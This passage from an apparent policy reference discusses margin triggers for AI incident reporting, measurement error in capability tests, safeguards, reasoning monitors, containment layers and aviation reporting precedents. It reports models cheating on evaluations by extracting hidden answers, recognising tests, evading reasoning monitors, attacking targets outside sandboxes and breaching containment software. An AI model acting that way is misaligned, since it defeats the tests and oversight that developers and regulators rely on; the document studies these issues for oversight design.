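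The published definition of Critical is also qualitative, and OpenAI relied partly on trials that its own experts supervised. In one trial, Astra built a working attack on the official release of a browser after about 41 hours. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-style challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because the definition refers to hardened systems, someone who saw only Irregular's results might have placed Astra below the threshold.

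### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind ties its internal alert thresholds to its testing schedule. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an alert should flag when a model may reach a Critical Capability Level, the company's name for a capability threshold, before the next full assessment. The distance between the alert threshold and the critical level is the "safety buffer". If a critical level corresponded to a score of 80 and a model might gain 15 points before its next assessment, the alert would have to come at 65 or lower. DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer.

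DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. It checks later versions for meaningful new abilities and repeats the assessment if these could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. If a model sets off an alert but DeepMind concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, the response plan may include moving the alert threshold.

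An alert of this kind has already been triggered. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archived copy with commentary, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. An outsider could infer that, in Google's judgement, the margin had become smaller than the buffer but was not zero.

That judgement has become harder to check. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described a "specific" alert threshold attached to a set of tests. The April 2026 version also lets the threshold draw on expert assessments and other information. This may make the alerts more accurate, since a single test can mislead, but outsiders can no longer assume that there is a test score to compare with a fixed number. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall but finds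 that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### How wrong a test score can be

METR (2026) tried in June to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such cases:

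| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these methods is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. If a law had required a report at 60 hours, OpenAI would have had to file one under two of the methods but not under METR's usual one.

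METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The measurements also have sources of error besides cheating. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

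A more common error is under-elicitation, where a test fails to draw out everything a model can do. Refusals alone can have a large effect. On the test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as failures and 90% if they counted as successes, and the true figure lies between the two. The threshold was 80%, so the choice of method decided whether any margin was left. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion of an earlier Anthropic policy, an employee of the company acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in its testing but thought the risk was low because the models were far from the thresholds. That argument was reasonable when margins were wide, but it gets weaker as they shrink.

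Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found mentions of this in Astra's written reasoning in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rate of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. A model might behave well because it has recognised a test, which would make the safety margin look too large. It might also take a forbidden action only because it has concluded that its surroundings are not real, which would make the margin look too small. The UK's AI Security Institute raised this second possibility about its own results.

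The institute's results also depended on the wording of the instructions. It placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where the internet appeared to be open by accident. The model went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A regulator comparing two companies with identical models would therefore see a thirtyfold difference if one company's test used the first instructions and the other's used the second.

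### Strength of safeguards against misuse

Developers measure safeguards by trying to get past them. In tests by SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, OpenAI's Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol. On OpenAI's own set of severe biological requests, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time. The two sets contain different requests and are scored differently, and SecureBio has noted that when a model does answer, how dangerous the answer is can vary considerably. Still, if a law required developers to block 95% of harmful requests, OpenAI would comply on its own test and be in breach on SecureBio's.

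Even at 99.8%, an attacker who can keep trying may eventually succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, 500 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and companies close attackers' accounts. OpenAI therefore also runs a test that the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

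A report that testers found no weakness in a model's safeguards means little unless it also states how long they looked and what information they had. Four private firms tried to get round Astra's safeguards and found no methods that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's automated searches did find new methods that got the model to help write attacks, and the company took steps to block them. Those searches had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

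A developer could promise that its failure rate won't rise, even though it would be hard to name a rate that is safe for every product. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to keep its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first version it introduced. A reporting rule could similarly require a developer to register its result on a fixed test when it releases a model, repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the filters, and report any drop larger than a stated amount.

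A fixed test becomes less reliable over time because developers train their models to resist known attacks. OpenAI tries to correct for this by taking half the prompts in one of its tests from an attacking system that it did not use in training. A regulator would similarly need an outside tester to keep some test requests secret from the developer.

### How far people can follow what a model does

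Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. A second model, called a monitor, can read this text and alert a person if it finds signs of misbehaviour. To measure how well this works, OpenAI gives the main model tasks in which a grader can establish what it did, then checks how often the monitor's answer is right. The score is the share of misbehaviour cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that caught 90% and cleared 80% would score 0.72.

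OpenAI announced on the day it released Astra that the model had become harder to monitor than Sol. Astra writes shorter reasoning that more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Two related measurements suggest why this may get worse:

- Astra can control what it writes. When users told models to reason in some unusual way, such as only in lower-case letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length samples, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%.
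- Astra needs to write less. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that, without any written reasoning, it can solve mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

A single "monitorability" score would hide differences between types of monitor. A monitor given only the written reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol, and a monitor given everything also did worse at most lengths. A monitor given only the model's actions did better, though OpenAI attributes part of this to quirks of the tests. A rule would therefore have to specify which monitor to use. The one given everything is probably the best choice, since OpenAI uses that type in practice.

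OpenAI writes in its system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It did not say where the limit lies, so nobody outside the company can calculate the margin yet, but it promised to share more in the coming months.

A falling count of bad behaviour is not a substitute for measuring monitorability. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better behaved, and it may well be. But METR had warned in June that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The lower count could mean that the safety margin has grown or that the monitor has stopped working,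 and the drop in monitorability makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

Few outsiders can check. Apollo could not see Sol's written reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. The AI Security Institute had planned to use summaries of the reasoning in its cybersecurity tests, but found up to 80% of them missing on long tasks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile".

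### Containment layers in working order

A developer can put several barriers between a model under test and the outside world, such as a sandbox, a block on network traffic and a system that halts suspicious work. The indicator would be the number of barriers that pass inspection. A developer that required at least two working barriers for every test could promise to report whenever fewer than three passed.

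The number of layers is a useful measure of safety only if the layers fail independently. If each of three layers fails once in 100 tests, for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together about once in a million tests. If all three depend on the same settings file, one mistake in that file can disable all three, and the rate may be closer to one in 100.

A layer that works against one model can also fail against another. OpenAI asked its models to break into 22 pieces of software like those it uses in its own systems, mostly to process files and control network traffic. Sol broke into one and Astra into 10. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these components alone, since stronger barriers surround them. But a developer that had counted them as working layers for Sol would have been wrong to count them for Astra. The fair test of a layer is whether the company's most capable model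 has tried to get through it and failed.

Apart from that test, containment is fairly easy to check. An inspector can try to reach an outside website from inside the test environment, and developers can automate such checks and run them all the time. OpenAI says it is building systems to test its boundaries continuously against simulated attacks. After it concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level, it kept a significant number of training and testing jobs paused until they met a stricter security standard. To do that, it must already have a list of which jobs meet the standard, and a regulator could ask for it.

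### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of the five to measure. A company training a model on 20,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about two weeks and the American states' threshold of 10^26 after about 145 days. The company can track the total by the hour, and an auditor could check it against the number of chips, the time they ran and the electricity they used.

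Compute is only an indirect measure of danger, and it becomes less informative as developers learn to do more with the same amount. Researchers combine computing and efficiency in a measure called effective compute. In an example from Anthropic's policy, a developer that triples its computing while its methods become three times as efficient has increased its effective compute ninefold. If methods kept improving threefold each year, in two years a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with only 1.1 × 10^25, and the American thresholds would not cover the new model.

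Compute may be more useful for deciding when to run other tests. An earlier Anthropic policy required a comprehensive assessment if effective compute had grown more than fourfold, or six months had passed, since the last one. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month rule would apply first. If growth sped up to 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase would take less than four months, and the compute rule would apply first. A critic discussing the policy objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, which left the timing loose.

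Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026 with Risk Reports, which cover its models' abilities, the threats they pose and the safeguards in place. The company publishes them every three to six months, according to AI News' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*. It now says it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe. In April, Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, to request outside reviews of the reports. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but note that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

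Anthropic has kept one numerical threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. The company would consider it met if progress reached double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. In its example, that means an 81-fold scale-up in a year instead of a ninefold one. Anthropic adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter requirements, may be sensible. A rule requiring a report when progress reaches one and a half times the normal rate, or 27-fold a year, would be a margin trigger of this kind. Agreeing on the normal rate would be difficult, since nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI's help.

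### What a law could require today

A legal duty needs a number that two competent people would calculate the same way from the same records. Compute meets this standard, which is why legislatures already use it. Containment could meet it once a regulator defined what counts as a working layer. It is the best candidate for a new duty because the checks take few resources and do not depend on how a model behaves.

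A law could require developers to report when a model's safeguards perform worse than the result they registered at release. It could not yet set a single failure-rate threshold for the whole industry. SecureBio's result for one model was 82.9% and OpenAI's for the same model was 99.8%, so whether the model met almost any threshold would depend on which result was used.

A capability score could trigger a duty to report if the developer has specified beforehand the test, the score and how refusals are counted. OpenAI has nearly done this in biology, so a law could require it to tell the regulator when a model passes one of its indicative thresholds. Passing the threshold would be enough to trigger the duty, though the company could argue in the same report that the model was safe. Cybersecurity and AI research are not ready for this. In those areas, a regulator could ask a developer whether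 it can rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, and on what evidence, but a company that answered yes in good faith would be hard to prove wrong.

For now, oversight of a model's reasoning can support only a request for information. A regulator might ask for the monitor's results with each new model, the value of OpenAI's unstated limit, and access to the full written reasoning for a government tester. If OpenAI published that value and kept the test the same across models, the regulator could turn the request into a requirement.

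## Where should the trigger be set, and how should the rule be worded?

A developer should have to report early enough that someone can respond before its model reaches the limit, even if the model keeps improving and the last test understated its ability. In the example below, the limit is a score of 100 and the reporting level is about 70. The wording needs as much care as the number, because even with a well-chosen level, a developer can avoid reporting by skipping the test, replacing it, or taking months to decide what the result meant.

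### A formula for the reporting level

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* requires the operator of a US nuclear reactor to set each automatic safety device so that it will correct a problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit. The right setting for a device that responds to pressure therefore depends on how fast the pressure can rise and how long the device takes to work.

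The same reasoning gives a formula for AI. The formula and its numbers are this reference's own illustration and do not come from any law or study:

*Margin at which to report = (growth per month × total delay in months) + (1.645 × standard error)*

The total delay runs from one test until the response to the next test is complete. The standard error is the typical size of the error in a single test result. If errors follow a normal distribution, a result will be more than 1.645 standard errors too low 5% of the time.

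Suppose that:

- the limit is a score of 100 on a test of some dangerous ability
- the model's score grows by 5 points a month
- the developer tests every 2 months, the report takes half a month and the response takes another 1.5 months, for a total delay of 4 months
- the standard error is 6 points.

The score would grow by 5 × 4 = 20 points during the delay, and the allowance for error is 1.645 × 6, or about 10 points. The developer should therefore report when the margin falls below 30 points, which happens when a test score is above 70.

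An unlucky case shows why the level has to be that low. A test reads 69, so the developer reports nothing, but the true score is 79. Two months later the true score is 89, and the next test almost certainly reads above 70. Reporting and responding take another two months, by which time the score is 99. Without the allowance for error, the reporting level would be 80. A test could then read 79 when the true score was 89, and the response would not be ready until the score had reached 109.

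Fisheries managers use a similar allowance. A software manual by Magnusson gives the formula, which it takes from the technical guidelines of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, or ICES (2017). The limit is a minimum weight of spawning fish, and managers multiply it by exp(1.645 × standard error) to get a precautionary level. If their estimate of the stock is above that level, they can be at least 95% sure that the true stock is above the limit. With a limit of 100,000 tonnes and a standard error of 0.2, the precautionary level is about 139,000 tonnes. (The formula multiplies because the error is on a logarithmic scale.)

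Growth is the hardest input to estimate in AI. If the score grew by 10 points a month instead of 5, the reporting level would drop from 70 to 50. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting reporting levels very conservatively while the science of testing AI models is still young.

The formula also works if a developer counts in models instead of months. On OpenAI's protein test, the threshold is 0.60, and the score rose by 0.10 from one model to the next. If the company tested once per model and took until the next model to respond, the growth term would be 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. The reporting level would then be 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 before any allowance for error. Astra, the newer model, scored exactly 0.40, so any allowance for error would have made a report due.

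### False alarms and missed warnings

Now suppose the model's true score stays at 60, so there is no growing danger to report. A test will still give a score above 70 about 5% of the time. With six tests a year, the developer will send at least one false alarm in about 25% of years. The table shows how other choices would change this figure.

| Choice | Reporting level | Chance of a false alarm in a year if the true score stays at 60 |
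|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70 | 25% |
| 99% confidence instead of 95% | 66 | 64% |
| A test every month | 75 | 7% |
| A standard error of 3 instead of 6 | 75 | Almost zero |
| Two consecutive readings above the level | 70 | 1% |
| The same, with the level lowered to keep the warning time | 60 | 67% |

Requiring two consecutive readings nearly removes false alarms, but the developer must wait two more months for the second reading. The score grows by 10 points in that time, so the reporting level has to drop to 60 to provide 10 more points of margin. A model that stays at 60 would then set off the trigger in two years out of three, which is worse than under the original rule. Requiring two readings is a good choice only if the models regulators want to leave alone score well below 60.

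More frequent tests shorten the delay. With monthly tests it falls to three months, so the developer can report later and still send fewer false alarms. A more precise test has the same advantages, but halving the standard error would take about four times as many questions, assuming errors on different questions are independent. Extra questions would not correct a mistake that affects all of them, such as a poor choice of prompts.

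A missed warning is also worse than a false alarm, because it may leave the regulator unaware until the model has passed the limit, while a false alarm takes up staff time. A false-alarm rate of 25% a year is therefore tolerable. If ten companies each tracked five indicators under the original rule, and every model stayed at 60, the regulator would receive about 14 false alarms a year, and a small office could look into each of them.

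### A short notice within 24 hours

The example allows half a month for the report, which is too short for a full investigation. In other industries, companies often send a short notice first and explain later. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the same for AI, with the first notice due within 24 hours.

Under this proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before it released a frontier model. The case is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. The developer would have to report an incident to a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it, through a phone line or mailbox that someone monitors at all hours. The report would briefly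 describe the incident, its effects and the developer's response so far.

Ortega bases the deadline on existing rules. Nuclear plants must report events within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an engineered organism escapes containment. Airlines must report accidents immediately, with whatever information they have. These rules also cover the loss of a safeguard. In 2024, a Connecticut nuclear plant reported that its secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor core was about to melt.

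Ortega illustrates the proposal with an invented attack. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to employees of the electricity grid. In its national security case, the developer had claimed that the model's safeguards would prevent such misuse, so the misuse counts as an incident. The developer calls the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the grid before the attack takes place. The agency does not start to investigate how the attacker got past the safeguards until 20 days after the report. If the developer had waited to send one complete report, the warning would have come weeks too late.

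The formula shows what waiting would cost in margin:

- With a notice after one day, the total delay is just over 3.5 months. The reporting level rises to about 72, and a model that stays at 60 causes a false alarm in 11% of years.
- With a single full report after two months, the total delay is 5.5 months. The reporting level drops to about 63, and the same model causes a false alarm in 91% of years.

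A regulator that accepts a single late report will therefore get either late warnings or almost constant ones. Wei and Heim also suggest requiring companies to report severe AI incidents in phases, because an early notice lets officials decide whether to respond while the company is still investigating.

A first notice also lets the developer repeat the test without delaying the report. The developer can report the first reading above 70 within a day, repeat the test straight away and put the new result in the full report. If the second reading is 61, the regulator can close the file. But if the prompts were badly chosen, a repeat with the same prompts would probably contain the same error, so agreement between the two readings is evidence only against random error.

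Ortega concedes that 24 hours may be too short for a developer to understand an incident. This matters less for a margin trigger, because the first notice only has to give the test, the score and the date. Ortega also leaves open how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, a question that a numeric threshold avoids.

Another weakness of the proposal, and of any rule based on a company's own claims, is that a developer that claims little in its national security case will have little to report. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, though Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

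### What a trigger needs before it can work

Regulators can test whether a rule is usable by applying it to real cases before it becomes law. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applied event triggers to real cases to find out when an AI incident in one country calls for an international response. The paper is another version of the stress test that proposed immediate alarms for stolen model weights.

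One paper draws eight criteria from California's SB 53, the EU AI Act, its Code of Practice and the incident rules of other industries, and arranges them as a flowchart. A user first checks whether the incident is in scope and whether it is on a short list of threats that require immediate escalation. Later questions cover related incidents, the severity of the harm, its spread across borders, whether it can be reversed, and near misses. The paper applies the flowchart to ten documented incidents and to invented variants of them.

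| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate to other countries | State-backed hackers' use of Claude; sexualised deepfakes from xAI's Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; disinformation planted to end up in AI training data |
| Send an alert | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly defamed a software maintainer |
| No international action | An alleged poison plot; military targeting systems; an alleged failure to warn police before a school shooting |

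The flowchart worked best for incidents with a clear beginning and a visible role for AI, and badly for harm that builds up from many small cases. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak, but the deepfakes did not pass the flowchart's severity test, which required harm at the second-highest of five levels in at least one category. They scored at the middle level in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those scores. The case escalated only because the harm had crossed borders. Gomez and colleagues call their own severity test "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm.

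The paper concludes that an escalation rule also depends on definitions of what it counts and data for the person who must apply it. The severity scale failed because its definitions did not fit the harm. Data were missing in nearly all ten cases, most often because developers held the logs and internal safety assessments. Legal terms also caused problems. An official under time pressure cannot easily tell whether an event infringes what the EU Act calls "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", so the paper recommends that regulators agree beforehand on measurable substitutes for such terms.

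Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would give the right answer, and there is no agreed list of right answers. The exercise is better evidence of where the wording is inadequate. None of the criteria is a margin trigger, but margin triggers have the same requirements. A rule that fires at a score of 70 needs a definition of the test, and the regulator needs access to the scores.

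Companies often leave out an even more basic definition, the most risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that each company should state this limit, ideally as a probability and a severity, separately from the indicators it uses to track risk. OpenAI received partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not explicitly link this definition to its capability thresholds. If a rule gives only a test score, nobody can tell whether a later change to the score makes the rule stricter or looser.

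### Levels, trends and small changes

A trigger can depend on the level of an indicator or on how fast it is changing. A level is sometimes useless as a trigger. For example, OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of conditions such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, so a rule that fired whenever such harm existed would fire constantly. In their study of escalation criteria, Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend escalating when the harm rises abnormally above its usual rate.

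The rate of change may also be the danger itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposed threshold for automated AI research on the observed rate of AI progress, whereas it starts from expected harm for biological and cyber misuse.

But a trend takes time to measure. If two tests two months apart each have a standard error of 6 points, a model that is gaining 5 points a month could appear to be gaining 13 or losing 3. Four tests over six months would narrow the range to about 2 to 8 points a month. A new model has no such history, so a rule for AI should start with a fixed level. It could add a forecast, like the European insurers' three-month rule, once there are enough results.

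A regulator that uses several indicators must also decide how to combine them. If any one of three independent indicators can trigger a report, and each gives a false alarm in 25% of years, the developer will send at least one false report in 58% of years. If all three must pass their trigger levels at the same time, false alarms almost disappear, but a developer can avoid reporting by keeping a single score low. Since a report is a small burden, any one indicator should be enough to trigger it.

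Hastings-Woodhouse similarly recommends requiring reports at regular intervals, after a set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. The company policies she reviewed in 2025 called for new tests when effective compute grew by a factor of between two and six. She notes that the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to disclose their plans for large training runs and the results of certain safety tests. It never required them to run particular tests or report particular abilities.

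Small changes can add up without triggering a rule that applies to each one separately. If a developer must report any update that makes its safeguards 5 percentage points worse, five updates that each make them 2 points worse would make them 10 points worse without requiring a report. The rule should compare each result with the one the developer registered at release, or add up the changes as the nuclear industry's 50°F rule does. Similarly, EU financial rules require firms to add together related computer incidents that share a cause or fall within a rolling six-month window, according to Gomez and colleagues.

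### Missing tests and the start of the clock

In the example, a developer that skips one test lets the score grow by another 10 points unseen. A missing measurement should therefore be a reason to report. Under the nuclear rules, an operator that finds an automatic safety system is not working properly must notify the regulator, even if the plant never came near a safety limit. An AI rule should likewise require a report when a test does not work, including when it produces no robust score, as happened with METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

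The reporting clock can start when the developer measures the score, when somebody at the company learns of it, or when somebody should have known. Suppose a computer records a score of 73 on 1 May, an analyst opens the file on 11 May, and a safety committee agrees on 29 May that the model has passed the reporting level. With a 24-hour deadline, the report could be due on 2, 12 or 30 May. The four weeks between the first and last dates would use up almost 5 points of margin.

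If the reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of a breach, the company can delay it by not looking at its test results. Starting the clock when the company should have known removes this advantage, but lawyers may argue about how soon a careful company would have looked. For tests graded by a computer, it is best to start the clock at the time of measurement, since the computer records it. If people must grade the answers, the rule can set a fixed period for grading and start the clock when that period ends.

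### Who decides, who receives the report and who can change the rule

If the trigger is a fixed number, nobody has to judge whether it has been met. That matters because companies' thresholds now differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Some indicators will still need judgement, and for those the rule should prevent managers from holding back a report. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling the rule on CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence warnings. Any official could write a warning, and the National Security Agency sent it to all recipients at once. In its first year, the system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

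Exceptions also need precise wording. Some US states did not require companies to report data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, companies failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this gap saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

Mandatory reports usually go to a regulator, which can act on them. Wei and Heim warn that a regulator may not want to receive reports that make it look bad, and that agencies without regulatory powers are less exposed to this pressure. The developer should have a single address for sending the notice, whichever agency receives it. The US Coast Guard runs one such centre, which takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each one to the right agency. The first notice should be confidential, since the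 run on money-market funds showed that a public threshold can do harm.

Any number in the rule will need to change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a metric that works today may not work as well in a year, and gives training compute as an example of an early measure that went wrong. The EU can adjust its compute threshold for this reason. But if the developer can change the level alone, it can raise it to 80 when a model reaches 69. Nuclear operators propose their own settings, but these become part of the plant's licence.

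An AI regulator could similarly let developers propose changes but decide on them itself. A 90-day notice period would be longer than the two months between tests, so at least one more test would take place under the old rule. But the regulator should be able to lower the reporting level immediately, because a sudden jump in ability could use up the margin before the notice period ended.

### A model clause and two ways round it

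The clause below, also this reference's own illustration, combines these choices in about 110 words. "The Office" is whichever agency receives the reports.

> The developer shall run the registered test, with the registered prompts, on its most capable model, released or not, at least every 60 days. If any run scores above 70, or a test is overdue, incomplete or invalid, the developer shall notify the Office within 24 hours. Time runs from when the score is recorded or from the date the test was due. The developer shall not delay the notice for internal review. The developer shall send a full report, including a repeat test, within 30 days. Only the Office may change the test, the schedule or the reporting level. It may lower the level immediately but shall give 90 days' public notice of any other change.

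Suppose a developer has a test due on 1 June. On 20 May its staff run the test as a "rehearsal", and the model scores 74. They then train the model to refuse such questions, and on 1 June it scores 66. The clause counts any run, so notice was still due on 21 May, but the Office would need access to the developer's logs to discover the rehearsal. If the staff rehearsed on a near-copy of the test, the clause would not apply to that run. The registered scoring method should therefore count refusals as correct answers, so that training the model to refuse cannot lower its official score.

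Counting every run increases false alarms. If the developer ran the test 20 times a year on a model that stayed at 60, it would send at least one false alarm in about 62% of years. Most of these false alarms would end with the repeat test.

Another developer tests its model without any tools, and the model scores 64. Its engineers use the same model with a web browser and a program that lets it check its work, which would raise its score to 78. The clause does not mention tools, so no report is due and the attempt succeeds. The Office could close this gap by adding "with the tools and settings that its own staff use" after "released or not". The score would then rise whenever the engineers built better tools, even if the model had not changed, so the growth rate in the formula would have to include those gains.

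## Does protection from punishment bring in more reports?

Even a well-worded trigger depends on people who are willing to report. For decades, aviation regulators have tried to encourage pilots and air traffic controllers to report by promising not to punish honest mistakes. These promises have probably brought in more reports, but the most striking figures exaggerate the effect. At one American facility, better detection raised the number of reported errors far more than immunity seems to have done in Denmark. It is also uncertain how much of this evidence applies to AI, because the aviation promises protect individuals, whereas an AI report usually comes from a company.

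### How NASA handles pilots' reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has had a voluntary reporting programme since 1975. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else can report an actual or potential safety problem. The reports go to NASA, the space agency, which cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the steps:

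1. The reporter describes the event on a form. A separate strip on the form carries the reporter's identity, so that NASA can ask for more information.
2. NASA staff screen the report. If it describes a crime or an accident, they pass it to the FAA and to prosecutors or accident investigators, with the name still attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
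4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved. Only then does it send urgent safety information to the FAA.

The FAA may not use these reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation another way, such as from radar, it may still formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or suspension on four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must also prove, using the returned strip, that he or she reported the event to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she knew or should have known about it.

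The programme restricts the use of a pilot's report much more fully than it shields her from punishment. Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude by mistake on 1 May, notices at once and reports it on 6 May. If the FAA later discovers the event from radar data, it can record a violation but will not suspend her licence. If she had waited until 20 May to report it, the FAA could have suspended her licence, but it still could not have used her report against her.

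### Denmark's change of law

NASA's programme does not show how many reports would have arrived without the waiver. Denmark allows a comparison because its law changed on a known date. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes how the chairman of the Danish controllers' association explained on prime-time television in 2000 why controllers did not report losses of separation, where two aircraft get too close together. They feared sanctions, so nobody learned from these events.

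Parliament passed a law that came into force in August 2001 and made reporting compulsory, with a fine for failing to report. The law also made it an offence to disclose a report and gave immunity from prosecution and discipline to anyone who reported within 72 hours. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year of its new reporting system, up from 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). But the new system also covered a wide range of lesser events, such as equipment failures and small departures from procedure. Reports of losses of separation are a fairer comparison, and they roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential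 and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to other governments.

Even the threefold rise may not be due to immunity alone. A controller who reported in 2002 might have been reassured by the promise of immunity or worried about the new fine, and the figures don't show which. The air traffic company, Naviair, also wrote to every controller, held briefings, introduced electronic reporting and set up a department that told people who filed reports what it had concluded.

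The immunity puts some pressure on people to report. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller remains immune only by reporting it too, so a controller who stays silent risks being punished.

Later European figures have a similar problem. Belgian controllers now file ten times as many reports per 100,000 flights and other movements as in 2010, according to *Safety culture*, a page from skeyes, which runs Belgian air traffic control. Reports rose by 62% between 2015 and 2016, but the company attributes part of the rise to EU Regulation 376/2014, which required staff to report more types of incident.

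Denmark's exclusions follow a principle called **just culture**, which protects people who make honest mistakes but allows punishment for gross negligence and wilful violations. In his foreword to the *Roadmap*, the psychologist James Reason estimates that organisations judge people culpable for only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events. If he is right, an employer can promise immunity for most mistakes and still punish the worst conduct.

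### Hidden errors at Dallas-Fort Worth

In the early 2000s, only 20 of the FAA's 524 air traffic facilities could automatically detect aircraft that flew too close together. These 20 were the centres that control aircraft at high altitude. Airport towers and approach control facilities mostly relied on controllers to report their own errors, and a controller who made an error came off radar duty for retraining.

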